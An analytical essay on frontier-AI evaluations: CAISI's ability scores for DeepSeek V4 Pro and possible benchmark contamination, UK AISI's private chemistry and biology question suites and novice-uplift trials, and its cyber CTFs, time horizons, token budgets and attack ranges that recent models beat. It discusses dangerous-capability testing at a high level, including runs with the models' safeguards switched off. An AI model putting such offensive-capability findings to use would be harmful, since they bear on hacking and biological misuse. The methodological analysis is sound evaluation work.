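The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) = *e*^(*θ* − *δ*). If two models with abilities *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is *e*^(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂). The ratio does not depend on the task's difficulty, *δ*, so the stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task.

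CAISI stretches the ability scale so that every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12, so GPT-5.5 has about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. (In July CAISI described the scale as multiplying the odds by ten every 400 points, which would make it 14 times. The tripling is rounded.)

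GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12 times DeepSeek's, which is different from solving 12 times as many tasks. If DeepSeek has a 10% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 9, and GPT-5.5's are 12 to 9, which is a 57% chance. Where DeepSeek has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has 92%, and where DeepSeek has 90%, GPT-5.5 has 99%.

Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus about 40, and the odds ratio is between 10 and 16. A different choice of benchmarks could well change the gap by more than that margin.

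CAISI converted the score into a time lag by finding an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also plotted the best American and Chinese models over time, and *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) highlights CAISI's finding that the gap has been growing.

The lag also depends on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. It gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Applied to the nine benchmarks above, this rule would give the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the weight each and PortBench a tenth, so the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek's model did badly would make up half the total. The actual weights may have been somewhat different, because CAISI fitted the model to 16 benchmarks in all. The rule also makes a single abstract reasoning benchmark count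 for as much as three mathematics contests. That is defensible, especially here, because the mathematics scores are so near the maximum that they hardly separate the models.

A single ability score also doesn't show how unevenly a model performs across subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but well behind it in hacking. The "eight months" figure is an average over these subjects, so someone who wants a model for a particular purpose would do better to look at the separate scores.

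### Does the gap point to contamination?

DeepSeek's model scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real faults from well-known public software projects, and 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini dropped slightly more, from 73% to 41%. DeepSeek's 30-point drop therefore may not mean that its model had memorized answers, even though models can train on the first benchmark and not on the second.

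The July report adds results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and for two more Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The last column of this table shows the share *c* of SWE-bench Verified that each model would need to have memorised if memory explained the whole drop. These figures come from the crude formula in the first section, in which a score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points | Share memorised, if memory explained it all |
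|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 | 54% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 34 | 58% |

On this reading, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini memorised exactly the same share, and Opus 4.8 memorised more than either. Anyone who accuses DeepSeek of memorisation because its score dropped would have to accuse Anthropic and OpenAI too. GPT-5.5 stands out because its score hardly dropped.

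It is more likely that PortBench is simply harder for most models, and that a harder test separates strong models from weak ones better. Suppose one model has 12 times another's odds of success on every task, and neither has seen any of them. A public benchmark has 70 easy tasks, which the weaker model solves 98% of the time, and 30 very hard ones, which it solves 5% of the time. The weaker model will score about 70% and the stronger one about 81%. A private benchmark consists entirely of tasks that the weaker model has a 44% chance of solving. There the stronger model will score 90%. The weaker model has dropped 26 points and the stronger one has gained nine, without any contamination. I have no evidence that SWE-bench Verified is built like this, but

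 any benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks will squeeze the scores together in this way.

Tuning to public tests remains possible. GPT-5.4 mini is a poor control because OpenAI may have tuned it to public coding tests too. The Opus models may be another example. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose by eight points, while the score on PortBench rose by less than one. Tuning to a public test could produce this difference, but so could chance, since the standard error for Opus 4.8 on PortBench is four points.

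Porting a whole program may also require a different skill from fixing one fault. A model can be good at finding the right line to change and still lose track of a long task, or use up its token budget before it finishes.

Selection may also partly explain DeepSeek's more flattering figures. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and CAISI found the model roughly level with the American frontier on the ones DeepSeek chose. A developer that selects its better results will make its model look more advanced than it is, even if it never trained the model on a test question.

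CAISI could narrow this down with data it probably already has, by estimating each model's ability from the public tasks alone, using this to predict its PortBench score, and seeing which models fall furthest below the prediction. GPT-5.4 mini allows a rough version of this check. It scored about the same as DeepSeek's model on both the public coding benchmark and the private one, where the three-point difference is well within the error. So there is little sign that DeepSeek's model gained more from public tests than OpenAI's did. If it did gain more, its combined score of 800 is too high, and the true lag is longer than eight months.

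### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI had used private benchmarks on DeepSeek before. In September 2025 it tested three of the company's older models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, some were private benchmarks CAISI had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1.

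The same pattern appeared on public tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%, according to scores CAISI republished that December. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 89.0% and 89.8%. Public tests had already shown that DeepSeek's models were much weaker at long tasks with tools than at answering questions. This makes the low PortBench score in 2026 less surprising and weaker evidence of contamination.

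*Breakpoint* (2025), another coding benchmark, deals with contamination differently. It takes a real software project, removes or damages important functions, and asks an agent to repair them using only the error messages from failing tests. The code that generates the tasks is public, so anyone can make new ones from another project, and can make them harder by choosing more complicated functions or damaging several connected ones at once. Outsiders can therefore repeat the test, which they can't do with PortBench. However, the undamaged project is usually public too, so a model may have memorized the original function.

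### An interested tester

The Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, presented the 2025 evaluation as a national victory. In a statement NIST published with the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) noted that the tests had left out DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a developer's essay, objected to the motives behind the evaluation and to its framing, and stressed that CAISI had found no malicious code or backdoors.

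When CAISI reported in 2026 that DeepSeek trailed on private tests, some readers were suspicious. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called ollin offered two interpretations. One was that DeepSeek had tuned its model to public benchmarks and the model was less capable in general. The other, "less-charitable reading" was that the American government had found American models to be best on tests that only it could run. As ollin pointed out, a tester can get such a result without faking anything, just by looking harder for bugs when some models do badly than when others do. A Chinese institute might do the same and reach the opposite conclusion.

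The objection is fair, but it applies to less of the evaluation than ollin thought. ollin counted CTF-Archive-Diamond as a private benchmark, an easy mistake in May, when CAISI described it only as its own, but outsiders can look up the underlying challenges. The ARC Prize Foundation controls the semi-private puzzles and can run them on any model. PortBench is therefore the only one of the nine benchmarks that nobody outside the government can check. UK AISI has also supported CAISI on a related point, as both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, although Britain is hardly a neutral party.

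CAISI had two answers to the charge of bias. The first was that it had committed to the whole suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks based on results. This matters because selective reporting can make one of two equally good models look better. Suppose a tester compares two such models on 20 benchmarks where chance alone produces differences of around four points. If the tester reports only the five benchmarks that favour the first model most, that model will appear to lead by an average of about five points. All five results would be genuine, and an outsider who repeated those tests on the same tasks might well find nothing wrong.

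A commitment made in advance prevents this, but readers have to trust that CAISI made one, because the evaluation gives no date or public record of it. CAISI could have published the list of benchmarks before DeepSeek released the model, without revealing any tasks. An advance commitment also doesn't prevent a suite from favouring one side from the start. A tester who already knows that Chinese models are weak at long tasks with tools can include more of them next time.

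There is no sign that CAISI has done this. It has changed its suite between evaluations, but not in a consistent direction. By July it had dropped ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark on which DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by the widest margin, and added ExploitBench, a hard public benchmark. However, one chart in the May evaluation is easy to misread. It shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside only those from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek lagged. CAISI fixed the suite in advance, but it chose which of the suite's benchmarks to show in the chart by their results, and left out the six on which DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 nearly tied.

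CAISI's second answer was that it had reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, which is good evidence that it had installed the model correctly. But a model can answer GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions in a single reply, whereas an agent working on PortBench has to call tools repeatedly. A small error in how the agent program passes on those calls could ruin the agent's work without affecting its answers to science questions. Even in simple tests, settings that look minor can matter. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the developer had recommended. CAISI also says that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent program and token budget.

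A faulty setup is still unlikely to explain the whole lag. DeepSeek's model used the same agent program on SWE-bench Verified and came within five points of Opus 4.6, so the program can't have been badly broken. The model also did worst relative to Opus 4.6 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which CAISI does not list among its agent tests. For PortBench, the best check would be to let DeepSeek's engineers, or somebody they trust, read a few transcripts and look for signs that the agent program had lowered the model's score. But each transcript contains the task, so CAISI would have to stop using the tasks it showed them.

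## The British chemistry and biology questions

Some of the marking guidance for UK AISI's chemistry and biology questions would stay hazardous even after the institute retired the questions. CAISI, by contrast, could show DeepSeek its PortBench transcripts without endangering anyone, though it would lose the use of some tasks. Models have also overtaken the human experts that UK AISI compares them with, so the institute has added other kinds of test.

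### Level with the experts

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives results for a small early set of 101 microbiology questions. Language models' accuracy on these questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

In May 2024, UK AISI reported results from a much larger private suite of more than 600 expert-written questions. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the automation of biology with laboratory robots. UK AISI tested five models, which it identified only by colours, and most of the models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. One model beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches. Models did worse at writing code for the robots, where they sometimes used functions that didn't exist.

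The experts had a doctorate or work experience in the subject. They could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each question on chemistry and automation, and eleven divided the advanced biology questions among themselves. With so few people, a different choice of experts might have changed the baseline noticeably.

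### How the institute writes and marks a question

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* how the institute writes its questions. Each question should relate to a particular risk, resemble something a real user would ask, be clear, and require more than memory or a quick search to answer.

A harmless question of this type might come from a novice baker: "I mixed dried yeast into water straight from the kettle. The dough hasn't risen after three hours, so how much longer should I leave it?" The baker wrongly assumes the dough needs more time. Under the marking guidance, an answer might be correct if it explains that the hot water killed the yeast and recommends starting again, partly correct if it gives only the explanation, and incorrect if it recommends waiting. The institute prefers this open form to multiple choice,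 where a model can find the right option by ruling out the others.

A second language model marks the answers using the guidance. Before the institute settles on a question, people or AI systems try to answer it, and the writers then revise the question and guidance together, usually two or three times. This can catch unfair guidance. For example, if the guidance for the yeast question also required the ideal water temperature, an expert baker would lose marks for leaving out something the novice never asked about.

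In the 2024 tests, the automatic grader passed fewer than 1% of the answers that human graders had marked incorrect. It disagreed with them more often about which answers were partly correct. The institute measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.52 between the grader and humans, and 0.8 between humans. If chance alone produced agreement on half the answers, these values would mean agreement on 76% and 90% of them. The institute has since improved the grader, and experts typically mark 50 of a new model's answers on each suite to check that it still works.

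The human baseline can also be inaccurate. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when people earned a base rate per answer and a bonus for correct ones, some typed short wrong answers to questions that looked too hard. That lowers the baseline and makes the models look better by comparison. Before large experiments, the institute now asks colleagues to look for ways to earn the money without doing the work.

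### From knowledge to help in the laboratory

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models beat the biology experts by 60% in relative terms, which means they scored about 61% (1.6 × 38%), so the biology set was not saturated. But once every leading model beats the experts, beating them no longer identifies a model that needs closer study.

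In May 2024, when models were only level with the experts, the institute described these questions as tests of knowledge retrieval and said it was working on longer tasks and on studies of human users. A model may know a lot of biology and still be unable to guide somebody through an experiment.

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes tests in which a model must write a full laboratory protocol, with step-by-step instructions, for work that would take an expert several hours to plan. In the published example, which is harmless, the model must explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants through pollen. An automatic grader marks the protocol from 0 to 10, and each mark also requires everything needed for the marks below it. A protocol marked below 5 lacks an essential component and would fail.

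The grader judged 86% of the petunia protocols by OpenAI's o1-preview to be feasible. Experts checked a small sample of protocols from various models that the grader had passed, and lowered the marks of more than 70% of them. Many of these protocols used a generic vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The grader had been too lenient in accepting this, because the rubric required a named vector. Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether that requirement was reasonable.

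The institute also tests troubleshooting, because experiments often go wrong even with good instructions. The best models scored about 83% on these questions, compared with 44% for experts. Another set adds photographs, such as one of a petri dish, and requires the kind of advice a novice would need. Models first beat experts on this set in mid-2025.

### Do novices do better?

UK AISI tested whether models help novices write a virology protocol by giving one group a model and another only the internet. The novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The institute does not give either group's success rate, so the result could mean a rise from 2% to about 9%, or from 20% to 54%.

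METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, but that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 novices over eight weeks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 who had leading models and the internet completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

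The models may still have helped. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. So few people finished the whole series of tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the institute's figure of 4.7 for writing protocols, so that figure is a poor guide to what novices could do in the laboratory with mid-2025 models, though newer models may help more.

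UK AISI has also run its own laboratory studies. It reports that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This may be because more determined novices used it more. Hong and colleagues, however, found no clear link between heavy use and success at growing cells. UK AISI says it hopes to publish more of its results, which might explain the difference.

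### Why the scores do not form one series

These tests measure different things on different scales.

| Test | What the score measures | Compared with | Result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | Quality of short answers | Experts, who scored 38% | Up to 60% above experts |
| Troubleshooting questions | Advice on failed experiments | Experts, who scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | Almost 90% above experts |
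| Questions with images | Advice based on a photograph | Experts, who scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Above experts since mid-2025 |
| Protocols | Feasibility, from 0 to 10 | PhD-level experts | First feasible protocols in late 2024 |
| Novices writing protocols | Odds of a feasible protocol | Novices with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds |

A model that answers the yeast question correctly might still write a bad bread recipe, and a good recipe might not help somebody who can't tell when dough is ready. If a model scores 61% on the biology questions and its successor writes a protocol worth 7 out of 10, nobody can work out from those scores how much the successor has improved.

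The institute can partly solve this by running older models on the new tests. It has done so for several kinds of task, which gives it a separate trend for each. But for some models released before 2025, it tested a later version and plotted the score at the original release date. If the later versions were better, progress has been faster than its charts show.

Even the question scores may not be comparable over the whole period. The institute had more than 600 questions in four areas in 2024 and two sets of more than 280 in 2025. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that the institute updates, regroups and expands its questions as its understanding of the risks changes. Without knowing which of the 2024 questions were kept, a reader can't safely compare the scores from the two publications.

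### How much secrecy the hazard justifies

The case for keeping the most dangerous questions secret is strong, because their marking guidance gives partial instructions and spares a would-be attacker the work of sorting good advice from bad. A large set of questions could be sensitive even if each one were harmless, because the choice of subjects would show which routes to harm worry the government.

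But this can't justify hiding everything. The institute says the answers to its basic biology questions are common in textbooks and online. It already separates some material by hazard. In its 2024 safeguard tests, it used a private set of harmful requests to see whether models would comply, and a set of benign questions on similar subjects to see whether the models' answers stayed accurate. It could probably publish a sample of retired textbook questions without helping anybody do harm.

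Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are correct and unambiguous. Experts may have scored 38% in biology because the questions were hard, or because the guidance required details that the questions didn't ask for, such as the water temperature in the yeast example. Mistakes in the guidance would also lower the highest possible score. If the guidance were wrong for a tenth of the troubleshooting questions, a perfect model would score around 90%, and the best models' 83% would be close to saturation.

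The petunia task shows what outside scrutiny could add. Any plant biologist can read about the dispute over the vector and judge whether the rubric was too strict. A hazardous protocol task may contain a similar flaw, but only people the institute allows to see the task can find it. Such a flaw could make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the grader passes a protocol that would fail, or less dangerous, if the grader rejects one that would work because the rubric's authors hadn't thought of that method.

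Outsiders also can't judge whether the questions are relevant to real misuse. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that public benchmarks are the only biological risk tests in use with results that readers can clearly interpret, because they usually come with example questions. Publishing the questions wouldn't be enough to establish their relevance, since good scores on public benchmarks also did not predict how much models would help the novices in the laboratory trial. The AI Security Institute itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

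Hazard is a much weaker reason for withholding basic statistics. Hong and colleagues used tasks that modelled a sensitive procedure, but they still published their group sizes, success rates and criteria for success after a board that included biosecurity and national security experts approved publication. UK AISI could presumably publish the success rates behind its figure of 4.7 without revealing the protocol.

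### What UK AISI releases

The institute publishes trends in scores but keeps the tasks private. Charts in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* show the best score so far at each date without naming the models, so readers can't compare a model's score with its developer's own results. The institute also gives most of the expert baselines and explains its general methods. It has published the instructions for its automatic grader, with the two worked examples removed.

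The summary of milestones at the start of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology with a chart of protocol tasks. Its caption calls the tasks in each domain "representative subsets of our full suite", but the institute doesn't explain how it chose them, or whether they represent the suite in subject, difficulty or results. The selection matters because the more detailed chart of protocol scores covers only three tasks. If the full suite had twelve protocol tasks and a model could do six of them, there would be an 18% chance that it could do all or none of three tasks picked at random. Choosing tasks to match the whole suite would reduce that risk, but readers would need to know what the institute had matched.

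Some people outside the institute see more than the public does. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte helped to design the long-form tasks and their rubrics, and the UK government says experts from its defence science agencies work closely with the institute. These specialists may well find mistakes that the public can't, but readers of the published scores can't tell what they find.

The public scores are also getting old, as they cover models released up to October 2025. As of late November 2026, UK AISI's blog listed no newer chemistry or biology scores for general-purpose models. Its two latest posts on the subject, from October 2026, were about specialised biological AI tools. One described a test of whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from published papers, and the other a test of whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models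 made them safer.

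## The British cyber tests and the models that beat them

UK AISI has published much newer results on hacking than on chemistry and biology, most recently on 1 December 2026. It has also had to replace its hacking tests more often. Since 2023 it has moved from small self-contained exercises to simulated company networks. OpenAI's models beat the hardest of these networks the first time the institute tested them on it.

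### From public exercises to a private suite

In 2023 most tests of language models were sets of graded questions. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved early to capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) because developers often gave it only a short time with a model before release. A program can mark a CTF instantly by checking whether the model has returned the right hidden string.

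The institute commissioned its own CTFs and adapted public ones. Public CTFs are almost certain to be contaminated, because people play them in competitions and post their solutions. But the competitions also leave a record of how many people solved each task and how long the first solver took. A private task has no such record, so the institute has to find experts to work through it before it can say how hard the task is for people.

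UK AISI now has a private suite of 95 tasks, which it calls narrow because each tests one skill in isolation. The tasks fall into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. UK AISI says apprentice tasks correspond to less than a year's experience, while expert tasks typically require more than ten years. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

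### Measuring ability in hours

The tiers are coarse, so the institute also estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 80%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI says it timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

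A simple way to get a horizon from a set of scores is to fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. CAISI used the same formula for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but with a task's difficulty in place of the logarithm of its length. CAISI estimated difficulty from the models' own results, whereas a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so it has a meaning outside the suite. The drawback is that some quick tasks are hard for models and some long ones are easy.

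Setting *p* to 80% gives a task length of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes 80% of 16-minute tasks would complete half of 64-minute tasks. The real curve may be steeper or flatter.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for growth since late 2024. The newer estimate uses few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend implied, but the institute's tasks were too short to measure how much better.

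### Six tasks at the top of the scale

The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once UK AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

If a model never fails, its scores don't show where the curve should fall. On tasks of up to 12 hours, the scores would be the same whether its success started to fall at 15 hours or at 150. The suite can therefore still give a rough lower limit for the horizon, but no useful upper limit.

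A perfect score on six tasks is weak support even for the lower limit. If the six tasks are a random sample of all hacking tasks of about that length, and the model can solve a share *q* of them, its chance of solving all six is *q*⁶. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%, so a perfect score is compatible, at the 95% level, with a model that would fail nearly two in five such tasks. A model that could solve 80% of them would get a perfect score about a quarter of the time.

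With one failure among the six, the limit would drop from 61% to 42%. To show that a model can solve at least 80% of tasks this long, the institute would need 14 tasks and a success on every one. Showing 95% would take 59 tasks, again with no failures. Running the same six tasks more often doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about tasks the institute hasn't written. The six are the long tasks that somebody happened to build, so they are not really a random sample, and the institute has only a few human timings for them.

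The suite could still separate models by tier for a while after it stopped being able to measure their horizons, because a task can require ten years' experience without taking ten hours. This may be why Mythos Preview solved the six long tasks but scored only 73% on expert tasks. The two results may also come from different checkpoints (versions of a model saved during its development). UK AISI got the 73% from an early checkpoint and does not say which one solved the long tasks.

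The models could have trained on these tasks, since UK AISI had been running its private CTFs on companies' servers for years. The institute doesn't discuss this possibility in its posts on the results. But leaks are unlikely to be the main explanation for them. METR's time horizons for software engineering, which are measured on different tasks, doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period. Models also improved quickly on the institute's simulated networks, which are much newer than the CTFs.

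### The 2.5-million-token limit

The limit on GPT-5.5 was a token budget, the amount of text a model may process and produce on one attempt. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens when it measures time horizons. A long task soon uses up this budget because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step.

The institute knows that this understates what models can do. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, it worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI models, and raised the limit to 50 million tokens on some of its private tasks. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

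UK AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of 4.6 doublings. Going from the ordinary limit of 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is 4.3 doublings, so at that rate a test run at the ordinary limit would miss about 23 points. A government deciding whether a model is dangerous would want to know this, since an attacker doesn't have to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

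The low limit may have more to do with time than money, because long attempts are hard to fit into a few days of access before a model's release. With 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10, so five attempts at each of the 95 tasks would cost less than $5,000.

UK AISI says the token limit keeps scores comparable and horizons measurable. Older models were tested with the same 2.5 million tokens, so if newer models had a larger budget, any gain in scores could come partly from the extra tokens. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated.

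The token limit handicaps some models more than others. Recent models make better use of large budgets than older ones did, so a fixed low limit probably hides more of their ability and makes progress look slower. But a model that reaches the same solution in fewer tokens will also have a longer horizon under the limit, even if it can't solve anything new. That makes progress look faster, at least to readers who care only about which attacks are possible. UK AISI could show the size of both effects by publishing each model's success rate at several budgets, as it did for the smaller set of tasks it ran with Irregular.

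### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

CTFs also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Ghanem complains that most of them run only on Linux, on a handful of machines that can all connect to each other. They contain few false leads, and nobody is watching for intruders. Real attackers spend a lot of time on tedious exploration, where a model may get stuck, but designers leave it out because human players would find it boring.

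UK AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must chain many attack steps. It looked at existing ranges first, but companies had designed them to train people or to test older kinds of AI. Ghanem theorizes that good ranges are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on a network with industrial equipment. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit for the narrow tasks.

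| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Not completed; average of 16 steps | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts; average of 22 steps | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

Counting steps gives partial credit, which a CTF normally doesn't. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. The steps are not equally hard, however, so a model that completes 22 of them isn't necessarily 22/32 of the way to a successful attack.

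The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview have the same name, so anyone quoting a score needs to say which one it belongs to. UK AISI reads the later results as a warning that a model can improve noticeably between releases. The change from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of that, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.37). The first completions of Cooling Tower are more persuasive, but there were only three.

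The early checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The range is meant to test attacks on industrial systems, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A single obstacle in a range can keep a model from reaching everything behind it, whereas in a suite of separate tasks it would affect only one task.

Each range is a single task, however many attempts a model makes at it. Ten attempts at The Last Ones give a fair idea of how often a model would beat that range, but they do not show how it would do on another company's network. UK AISI leaves the ranges out of its time horizons for this reason. Including them would not have extended the scale far, because going from a 12-hour task to a 20-hour one is about three quarters of a doubling, which takes three and a half months at the February rate.

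### How long a replacement lasts

The doubling time makes it possible to estimate how long a new suite will be useful. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 12 hours, the length of the longest narrow task. Tasks eight times as long would take an expert 96 hours, or almost two and a half working weeks. Eight is three doublings, so at 4.7 months each the horizon would reach these tasks in about 14 months. In general, tasks *k* times as long as the current horizon last for

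*T* = *D* × log₂ *k*

months, where *D* is the doubling time.

The 14 months start when the tester settles on the length of the tasks, before building them. During five months of building, the horizon slightly more than doubles. Tasks that were eight times the horizon are then less than four times it, and about nine of the 14 months remain.

| Doubling time | Tasks eight times the horizon last | Left after five months of building | Length needed for a full year of use after building |
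|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 19 months | About 4 times the horizon |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 9 months | About 12 times the horizon |
| 3 months | 9 months | 4 months | About 51 times the horizon |

The first row uses UK AISI's estimate from November 2025 and the second its estimate from February 2026. The third is hypothetical, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far enough above the trend that a tester should at least consider it. If a tester planned for a doubling time of eight months and it turned out to be three, a suite meant to last 19 months after it was built would last only four.

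A suite loses its usefulness gradually, though. With the curve above and *β* equal to 1, a model would already solve a third of the tasks that were eight times its 80% horizon. With each doubling of the horizon, the score would rise to 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. The suite would be most informative early in this sequence. Towards the end, each new model would score only a few points higher, and telling two models apart would take many more tasks.

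Timing people on long tasks also takes many hours of expert work. Timing three experts on each of ten 96-hour tasks would take 2,880 hours, or 72 working weeks. A year later, at the February rate, tasks just as far ahead of the models would be nearly six times as long. No institute can keep that up for many years. Institutes will probably have to rely more on estimates, which are least reliable for work that hardly anyone has been timed doing from start to finish.

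### Zero Energy

By April 2026 UK AISI had concluded that undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It built several harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security. The hardest was Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

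In The Last Ones, the institute had deliberately left a way through the network. It left none in Zero Energy, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so a model had to find weaknesses that the builders had overlooked or didn't know about.

GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part of the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

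Leaks can't explain this. Zero Energy was a new private range with no planted route to memorise, and the models saturated it the first time UK AISI tested them, so OpenAI had no old transcripts to train on.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. GPT-6 Astra had come out in September, so a model capable of beating the range was already on the market during those tests, although customers had a version with safeguards against hacking. By the simple arithmetic above, about one doubling should have occurred during the five months of building, but the builders of Zero Energy seem to have lost their entire lead in that time.

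#### What weakens the result

UK AISI switched off the models' safeguards, as it usually must to find out what a model can do. The results are therefore relevant to a government worried about stolen models or people who bypass safeguards, but they don't show what an ordinary customer could do with either model.

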